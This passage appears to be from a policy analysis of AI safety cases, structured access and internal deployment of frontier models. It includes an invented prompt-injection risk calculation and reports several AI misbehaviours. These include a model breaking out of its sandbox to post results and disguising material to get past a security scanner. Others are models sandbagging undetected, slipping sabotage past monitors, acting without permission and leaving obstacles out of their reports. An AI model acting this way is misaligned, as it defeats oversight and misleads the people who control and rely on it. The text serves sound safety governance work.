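A developer can present all this as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, and can't just report that its tests found nothing wrong.

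The phrase "in a given context" matters for affordances because a safety argument that holds for one deployment can fail for another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that deployment comes in many types and degrees, from access through an online interface to publishing the weights.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of safety argument, including that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that the measures controlling it are strong enough. A new tool can defeat the first of these by supplying what the system lacked, and the second by giving the system a way round the controls. Because a safety case puts its argument in writing, anyone reviewing a proposed tool can check which premises the tool would make false, which they couldn't do from a test score alone.

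OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

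The guidelines cover training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A company could follow them fully and still add a browser to a finished product without writing a new argument. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. At each stage, the company rightly evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. But adding a tool after release doesn't move a product to a new stage, so the stages alone wouldn't trigger another review.

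### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. A company's assistant can read its users' private documents, and the company wants to let it read outside web pages too. The hazard is prompt injection, where the assistant follows instructions hidden in a page as if its user had given them. In this example, the instructions are to send private information to the attacker.

The assistant would read 100,000 outside pages a month, of which 1 in 10,000 carries a planted instruction. In tests it obeys 2% of such instructions, and the guardrails fail to stop 10% of the resulting attempts. The expected number of leaks is

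100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.02 a month,

or about one every four years. If leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 21%.

At a thousand times the use, the same calculation gives 20 leaks a month, although the risk per page hasn't changed. So it matters what the company's criterion counts. A limit on leaks per page would allow the growth, and a limit on total leaks would not. Suppose the company has decided in advance to accept at most one leak a year. It can then vary its assumptions while holding use at 100,000 pages:

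| Change to the assumptions | Leaks a month | Leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 page in 1,000 carries an instruction | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| The assistant obeys 10% of instructions | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| The guardrails miss 50% of attempts | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| All three changes | 5 | 60 |

The original estimate is well within the limit, but any one of the changes would push it over. So whether the company should launch depends on how sure it is of the estimate's inputs.

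The developer can be fairly sure of the number of pages the assistant reads, because it can cap that number. It should be much less sure that the assistant obeys 2% of planted instructions. If that figure comes from one success in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%, and the upper end exceeds the limit. More testing would narrow the range. But testing can't establish how many pages carry planted instructions, because that depends on what strangers decide to do, and they may plant more once the assistant is popular enough to be worth attacking.

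A larger problem is that the calculation treats obedience as a matter of chance. Khlaaf warns against measuring software safety this way, because software failures are systematic, meaning that they are caused by the design and recur under the same conditions. The 2% might mean that one wording in 50 works every time. Attackers who discovered that wording would all use it, so the assistant would obey all ten planted instructions each month, and one would get past the guardrails. If the wording also defeated the guardrails, there would be ten leaks a month, 500 times the original estimate. The 10% figure is therefore useful only if the company measured it on instructions that the assistant had already obeyed, because wording that gets past one defence may also get past the next.

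The calculation is still useful. It shows that the company can't defend a launch with the numbers it has, and it suggests looking for a change that works even if the numbers are wrong. For example, the company could stop the assistant from opening private documents in any session in which it reads outside pages. The assistant would then have much less to leak, however many instructions from those pages it obeyed.

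### What weakens an assessment

An assessment can follow every step and still reach the wrong answer. The most familiar reason is *under-elicitation*, where testers fail to draw out what the model can do. The Code's requirement to match likely misusers and expected tools helps, but it covers only tools that someone has thought of. The safety margin is meant to allow for the rest, though the Code doesn't specify its size.

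Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because better tools and more attempts may not help. In the Apollo Research experiment on o3 described earlier, editing the model's written thoughts about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express. They also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training. Otherwise the model might learn to omit suspicious thoughts, and the developer would lose its best evidence of whether the model had noticed the test. Even with this precaution, the thresholds can account only for recognition that testers detect.

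New affordances can make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. For example, testers may set up imaginary shops to test a payment tool, and a model with web access can look up whether those shops exist. The developer can partly check for this by comparing test results with monitoring records after launch. If the system behaves worse in use than it did in the tests, the developer should also distrust the rest of the test results.

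Assessors can't estimate the probability of a scenario that nobody has imagined. The Code requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings. This seems right, because monitoring and the ability to stop a system quickly are useful against harms that the assessment didn't anticipate, provided the monitors can recognise them.

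Companies that run similar tests can also reach different decisions, because each sets its own criteria and they don't all assess the same risks. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, whereas harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must consider. A new affordance that let a model message millions of people could therefore matter a great deal under the Code but have no effect on an assessment under the framework.

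OpenAI has complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI has proposed common standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It would be even less useful for assessing affordances, since connecting a model to a bank account doesn't change how well it predicts text. Common standards would help, but they would have to cover configurations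 as well as models.

Finally, the assessor may have a stake in the result. The Code requires evaluations by outsiders with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. These evaluators must get adequate access, and evaluators stationed inside the company could get more. But besides the exemption for similarly safe models, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it starts looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. The developer itself then decides whether the risk is acceptable, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

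## Opening a system to the public

Public release is the largest change in affordances that most AI systems go through, because anyone with an account can then use the system.

### Why users count as an affordance

A chatbot affects the world mainly through people, who act on its answers, run its code or forward its messages. Having more users increases its influence and also changes what can go wrong.

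Failures too rare to show up in testing can happen many times a day after a public release. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have a 99% chance of never seeing it happen. If the public then holds 50 million conversations a day, the chatbot will give dangerous advice about 50 times a day. A clean test of that size also can't rule out a much higher failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 3 in 10,000, or 15,000 failures a day.

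More users also means more people trying to break the guardrails, and only one has to succeed, because a working jailbreak can be posted online. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other guardrails behind the refusals. But it shows why a refusal rate that sounds high can be inadequate for a product with millions of users.

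Finally, a widely used model repeats its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of having a serious flaw in their login page. If 1,000 programmers write the pages separately, the number of flawed pages will almost certainly be close to ten. If one model writes all of them and its errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that no page has the flaw and a 1% chance that every page does. The second case is much more dangerous, but the average error rate is the same in both, so measuring it won't reveal the difference.

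The kind of user matters as well as the number. A model that is safe for software engineers may be unsafe for children or people in a mental health crisis, and one that is harmless when most people use it may be very useful to a skilled criminal.

### Who gets access, when, and to what

A developer planning a release has to decide who will get access, when, and to what. The choice of what to release covers at least four levels.

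At the lowest level of access, people can only send queries. The developer writes the system prompt, sees the traffic and can refuse to answer. Business customers can often also write the system prompt, which lets them give the model a new role or a library of technical documents. The developer then no longer knows exactly what system it is supplying. Fine-tuning access goes further, because a customer's training examples can weaken the model's refusals, although the developer can still inspect the examples and shut down the resulting model. Someone who has the weights can query, prompt and fine-tune the model without the developer's knowledge. Publishing the weights is a separate decision, covered below.

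Controlling access in this way is usually called *structured access*. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers had concentrated too much on which information to publish. A trained model is information, stored in a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool that a developer can let people use without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

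Structured access needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the system and for what. Some are in the software, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers and refusing anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy, which determined users could otherwise do.

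Shevlane's best example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, so people couldn't use it at all unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Withholding information gave the researchers no way to allow good uses while blocking bad ones. Information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

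In an early example of staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. OpenAI could delay each release but couldn't take back weights it had already published. It kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let approved users reach the model through a web interface and an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). Shevlane treats this as an early case of structured access but notes that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

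### When releasing in stages works

Staged deployment is meant to let the developer learn from each stage while its mistakes are still small. Sharkey and colleagues suggest starting with trusted researchers who evaluate AI systems and ending with the public, with an audit before each new stage. This approach relies on three assumptions, each of which is sometimes false: that harms appear at small scale, that someone notices them before the next stage, and that the developer can withdraw access.

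Some harms appear only at large scale. If an assistant recommends the same obscure company's shares to everyone who asks for an investment tip, nothing happens with 500 testers, but with 50 million users the price shoots up and then collapses. Running the 500-person test for longer wouldn't have revealed the problem. Early testing also hides misuse, because the developer chose testers who are more trustworthy than the general public.

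Other harms begin early but stay hidden. According to OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". A few days is long enough to find out that a filter blocks too much ordinary work, but too short to catch an intruder who uses the model to get into a network and then waits a month. Developers can be slow to find problems even in their own tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that when OpenAI was reviewing what its newer models had done during testing that September, it said it might uncover further incidents.

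Withdrawal can also come too late. If someone has already obtained a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from a model, closing their account doesn't take it away. Stopping a system takes time, even when it has no customers. When a model in training got online on 20 September, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

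Staged release is most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as bad advice that users complain about. It helps least with rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for restricting these models, so for those a developer has to rely mostly on what it learns before release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because people might use it to exploit security flaws, according to a secondhand account in Foxxelabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026).

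The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the model on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The later version also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no earlier model had solved it at all. An access decision based on the early version would therefore have needed review, even though the product's name hadn't changed.

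OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos, but OpenAI handled access differently. Corsummit (2026) describes three tiers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defence programme launched in May: the standard model with standard safeguards, a version with deeper capabilities for verified defenders, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Capability results don't settle who should have access, though one matching score doesn't make the two models equally dangerous.

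### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of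 a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, was a little more reserved. It concluded that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target. Perhaps "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things, in which case the two findings may not conflict. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, which seems right given what its own testers had found.

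OpenAI released the model anyway, but gave different users different levels of access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version would help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with creating exploits. The model refused a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's benchmark results for Astra are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, so they reflect capabilities that ordinary subscribers could not use.

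The company also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It set hard or impossible hacking tasks next to tempting security infrastructure that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the infrastructure in 56% of these tests (48% in the launch post two days later), and Astra never did. But Mint reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. Both results can be true because the settings differed, but the first doesn't show that Astra generally stays within its limits.

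OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that the model was following instructions in these tests and that it broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI had added monitoring to every public use of Astra that involves tools, and this monitoring offers less protection if the model can hide from it when asked to than it would with a model that is easier to read.

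AISI has since found that Astra can do more than its earlier tests had shown. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range called Zero Energy, a company network that had undergone a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

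AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off, so they don't show what a member of the public could do. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. A real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace a security team. The result is still a strong reason to care about the quality of the safeguards, because they are most of what stops a subscriber from using this capability.

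### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify.

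Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task, but the same persistence can also lead a model to cross a limit. Nobody outside the company got access. OpenAI kept the underlying model to find out what had gone wrong, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports.

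This is probably the best evidence so far that pre-release tests can stop a launch. The faults were mainly in what the system tended to do (its *propensity*), so a release rule based only on dangerous capabilities could have missed them.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain had cited for shelving GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether the new models improved on GPT-6.1, but the problem clearly remained. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so thezvi argues that similar scores mean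 OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

OpenAI also found that both models resisted jailbreaks less than GPT-6 Astra had, and adjusted their refusals before release. Successful jailbreaks had also become more dangerous, because the new models were better at exploiting software flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a test on recent V8 and Chrome flaws in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 50.5% of attempts, at a quarter of the new Astra's price per token (the unit of text that providers charge for), so if the guardrails fail, an attacker can buy nearly the same ability for much less.

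RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra зламала найскладніший кібертест британського уряду* reports that when AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the model had launched with stricter safeguards and extra verification for wider access. That is a fair point about what the public can do with the model. But GPT-6.2 had already been on sale for two weeks when the results were published, so companies whose networks resemble the simulated one heard about the test only after the release.

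### Who gets left out

The main objection to selective access is that it leaves out some defenders without reliably stopping attackers. A large bank can join a trusted-access programme, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never hear of it. Attackers can use jailbreaks, stolen accounts or another company's model. Selective access also gives the developer a say in which security firms get the best tools.

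OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for people doing defensive work. The restrictions became tighter with GPT-6.2. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledged they limit legitimate vulnerability research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. Defenders outside the programme who upgraded therefore got less help with their work, even though the new model was more capable.

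The best reply is that defenders share software, so one group's access can protect many others. More than 30 open-source projects, including cURL and Python, were taking part in Daybreak, according to Blockchain News. When the maintainers of cURL, a file-transfer tool, fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Opening the advanced functions to everyone would give them to attackers on the same day. Attackers can use a new flaw at once, while defenders have to write a fix and get people to install it. Blockchain News also reports that AI now finds vulnerabilities faster than human teams can patch them, which suggests that many defenders need more help fixing flaws than finding them.

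This reply is weaker for software that only one organisation uses and for old systems that nobody updates, because giving the makers of popular software trusted access does little for the organisations that run them. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be vulnerable and advised taking legacy systems offline.

Shevlane answers the complaint about corporate power by arguing that structured access doesn't have to leave the decisions with technology companies, because other bodies could make them or governments could regulate them. An independent body could give defenders access based on what they protect instead of how much they spend. That would be fairer, but a small hospital with no security staff couldn't do much with a tool for finding exploits and mostly needs someone to install patches.

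## Using a model inside the company that built it

A company's own staff normally get a new model weeks or months before anyone else. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a company assesses risk only at public release, the model may by then have worked for weeks with access that customers never get.

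### How internal use differs from public deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system has to be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. For example, a model is internally deployed once it is writing the company's training code, but not while engineers are still debugging it.

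In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This works better for assessing affordances than a definition limited to models used only inside the company, because a model doesn't lose its access to the company's code when it is released to the public.

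Kwon and Casper compare internal use with public release. Members of the public are mostly anonymous and use a model through a logged interface with limited permissions. Employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, change the model's behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. The public version has filters and is trained to refuse some requests, whereas staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read proprietary code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

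Public release mainly increases the number of users, while internal use mainly increases what the system can access. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other. Outsiders are also much less likely to notice a problem with internal use, because no customers, independent researchers or journalists are using the system.

An AI company's staff may be able to use much stronger models than its customers can. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with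 Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so the real gain could be much smaller, but they show that staff were relying on models that nobody outside the company could buy.

### The case for assessing a model before staff use it

An assessment at release comes late and may depend on the model's own work. If the model wrote some of the safety tests or maintained the software that monitors it, a flaw in that work could make the model look safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successor.

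Stix and colleagues worry about two dangers that don't depend on a company releasing its system. They worry most about *scheming*, where a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming system that worked on AI research could gain computing power and influence over later models without anyone noticing. They also worry that a company that automated its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else and use the resulting power in ways that a government couldn't see in time to respond.

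Some models may never reach the public. Stix and colleagues expect this to become more common because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company could automate, and because keeping a model private gives competitors less to learn from. A company that assesses models only when it releases them would never assess these.

Much of this was speculative at the time, and the paper acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way about whether companies were using internal systems with little scrutiny. But the argument doesn't depend on a scheming model, because an ordinary mistake by a system that can start training runs or change production code could do serious harm.

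A small team can test a model on isolated machines with imitation credentials, and the company can wait for the results before letting other staff give it real tasks. This mostly answers the objection that the recommendation is circular because nobody can test a model without first running it inside the company. The tests themselves can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the company also needs some review before the first serious test. That review will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how earlier models behaved, how partly trained versions scored, and how good the isolation is.

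Another objection is that employees are trusted users. A company knows who they are, can check what they did, and can dismiss them. That is a good reason to let a few specialists use a version without refusals, which they may need for their research. But it mainly addresses misuse, and only partly, because a malicious employee could do more with an internal system than a customer could with the public one. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could also accidentally steer a system towards something harmful with a badly written prompt. And trusting an engineer is no reason to trust a model that works overnight with the engineer's credentials.

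Here too, one objection is that reviewing every version is too burdensome. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest writing a risk report, including an argument that the model is safe to deploy, whenever a *substantially* more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. This is a materiality rule, and again the company decides what is substantial.

A review before broad internal use seems worth the delay. It can be shorter than a release review because it involves fewer users, and it should focus on permissions.

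### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how some of the company's staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model, which is general-purpose, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Access was limited and monitored, but the model still did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

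Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on the company's Slack. The public benchmark's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

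In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the material the scanner was looking for. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both described this openly. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable by itself, so a control that approves or blocks one action at a time may miss what the whole sequence is leading to.

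OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, which its models had been bad at.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
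- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

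This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives neither the number of cases nor the share that the safeguards caught. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 60%, or from 80% to 99%. OpenAI also says the replays were imperfect. Because of randomness and gaps in the reconstruction, the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing twice, so an uneventful replay is hard to interpret. The replays also covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

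The "low severity" label is debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect, so the consequences were minor, but an assessor should probably judge the case by what would have happened if the command had worked.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. A review before internal use can still be useful. OpenAI knew that the new model could work for unusually long periods, and reviewers who started from that difference might have asked for longer tests before staff got access.

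The post doesn't mention the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the same month. Several uneventful weeks with one model in limited use were not good evidence about OpenAI's internal controls in general.

### What companies check before internal use

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Outsiders can learn from this statement that the internal use was extensive, but not what anyone checked before it began.

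Anthropic's risk reports go further, and METR has reviewed part of one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the company's August report, using a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. This disagreement is significant because an early warning is meant to make a company act before the risk is high. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, which was too late to affect the decision to let staff use those models.

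Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same phrase from Anthropic's policy. OpenAI promises independent evaluation in its Preparedness Framework when it is "available and feasible". Neither phrase requires a company to bring in outsiders before its own staff start using a model.

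### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all deal with internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that developers must plan how to manage the risks and must report on their safeguards and any remaining risks. The main difficulties are deciding when these duties begin and how to check that a company has met them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both explicitly mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that they leave important words such as "extensively" undefined. If 40 researchers at a company of several thousand run a new model day and night, the trial involves few people but could be one of the company's largest uses of AI by computation.

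Both laws require quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of the company's own framework, but neither defines which changes require an update in between. Anthropic finished three training runs in about four months, so one quarterly summary might have to cover more than one new model, and staff could have been using the first of them for weeks by then.

Companies have 15 days to report an incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. California's law protects some employees who report problems, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. New York requires developers to register, so the state knows who they are but not which systems they run internally. Regulators in both states get confidential summaries rather than the underlying test results, and cannot independently verify them.

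The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company would struggle to claim this exemption for a general-purpose model that automates AI research but also does other jobs. The Code's weakness is that the detailed Model Report, which must describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, isn't due until the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for a model that stays inside the company is the company's general safety framework. The Code does require companies to report serious incidents at any point in a model's life.

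Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product regulation, which is designed for companies that finish a product and then sell it. Internal systems often have no clear point of completion or sale, because a company can keep fine-tuning a model and connecting it to other systems without declaring a new version. The clearest example is the proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside a company, however dangerous they were.

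Illinois's SB 315 deals with verification more directly by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. States can also sue after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what a company's agents have been doing.

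### What developers could disclose

SB 53 and the EU Code don't specify what a company should disclose about internal use, so Charnock and colleagues propose a list. Under capabilities, a developer would publish its models' scores on tests of AI research skill and the share of its internal computation that goes to internally deployed models. Under usage, it would state what the models work on, how long they run without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. It would also describe its safeguards and how it has tried to defeat them. Under governance, it would state details such as which uses are prohibited and roughly how many employees have access.

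The question about human review may be the most useful. If experts check every change a model makes to the training code, they can catch bad ones, but if they check only one in a hundred, safety depends almost entirely on automated monitoring. Benchmark scores are less informative, partly because the strongest models score close to the maximum on some tests.

Disclosing a jump in the computation that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its plans, and might push competitors to automate their own research faster. A detailed description of a monitor could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This is sensible, but the public would then have to rely on those third parties, who would need to be able to verify the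 details.

A company can also audit itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) recommend auditors who report directly to the board, as they do in banks and other listed companies. Giving internal auditors access to sensitive material creates less of a security risk than giving it to outsiders. The paper's most relevant proposal for internal use is to audit the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and monitoring. These systems change more slowly than models, so the findings stay useful for longer. But internal auditors' independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

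### Embedded assessments

An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't see what permissions staff have given it, or whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. In their paper on the subject, Charnock and colleagues point to similar inspections in nuclear power, banking and food production.

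They recommend starting with three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and unresolved concerns would go to its board. The arrangement exposes trade secrets and takes up staff time. Supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away and restricting where they work next would reduce the risk to trade secrets.

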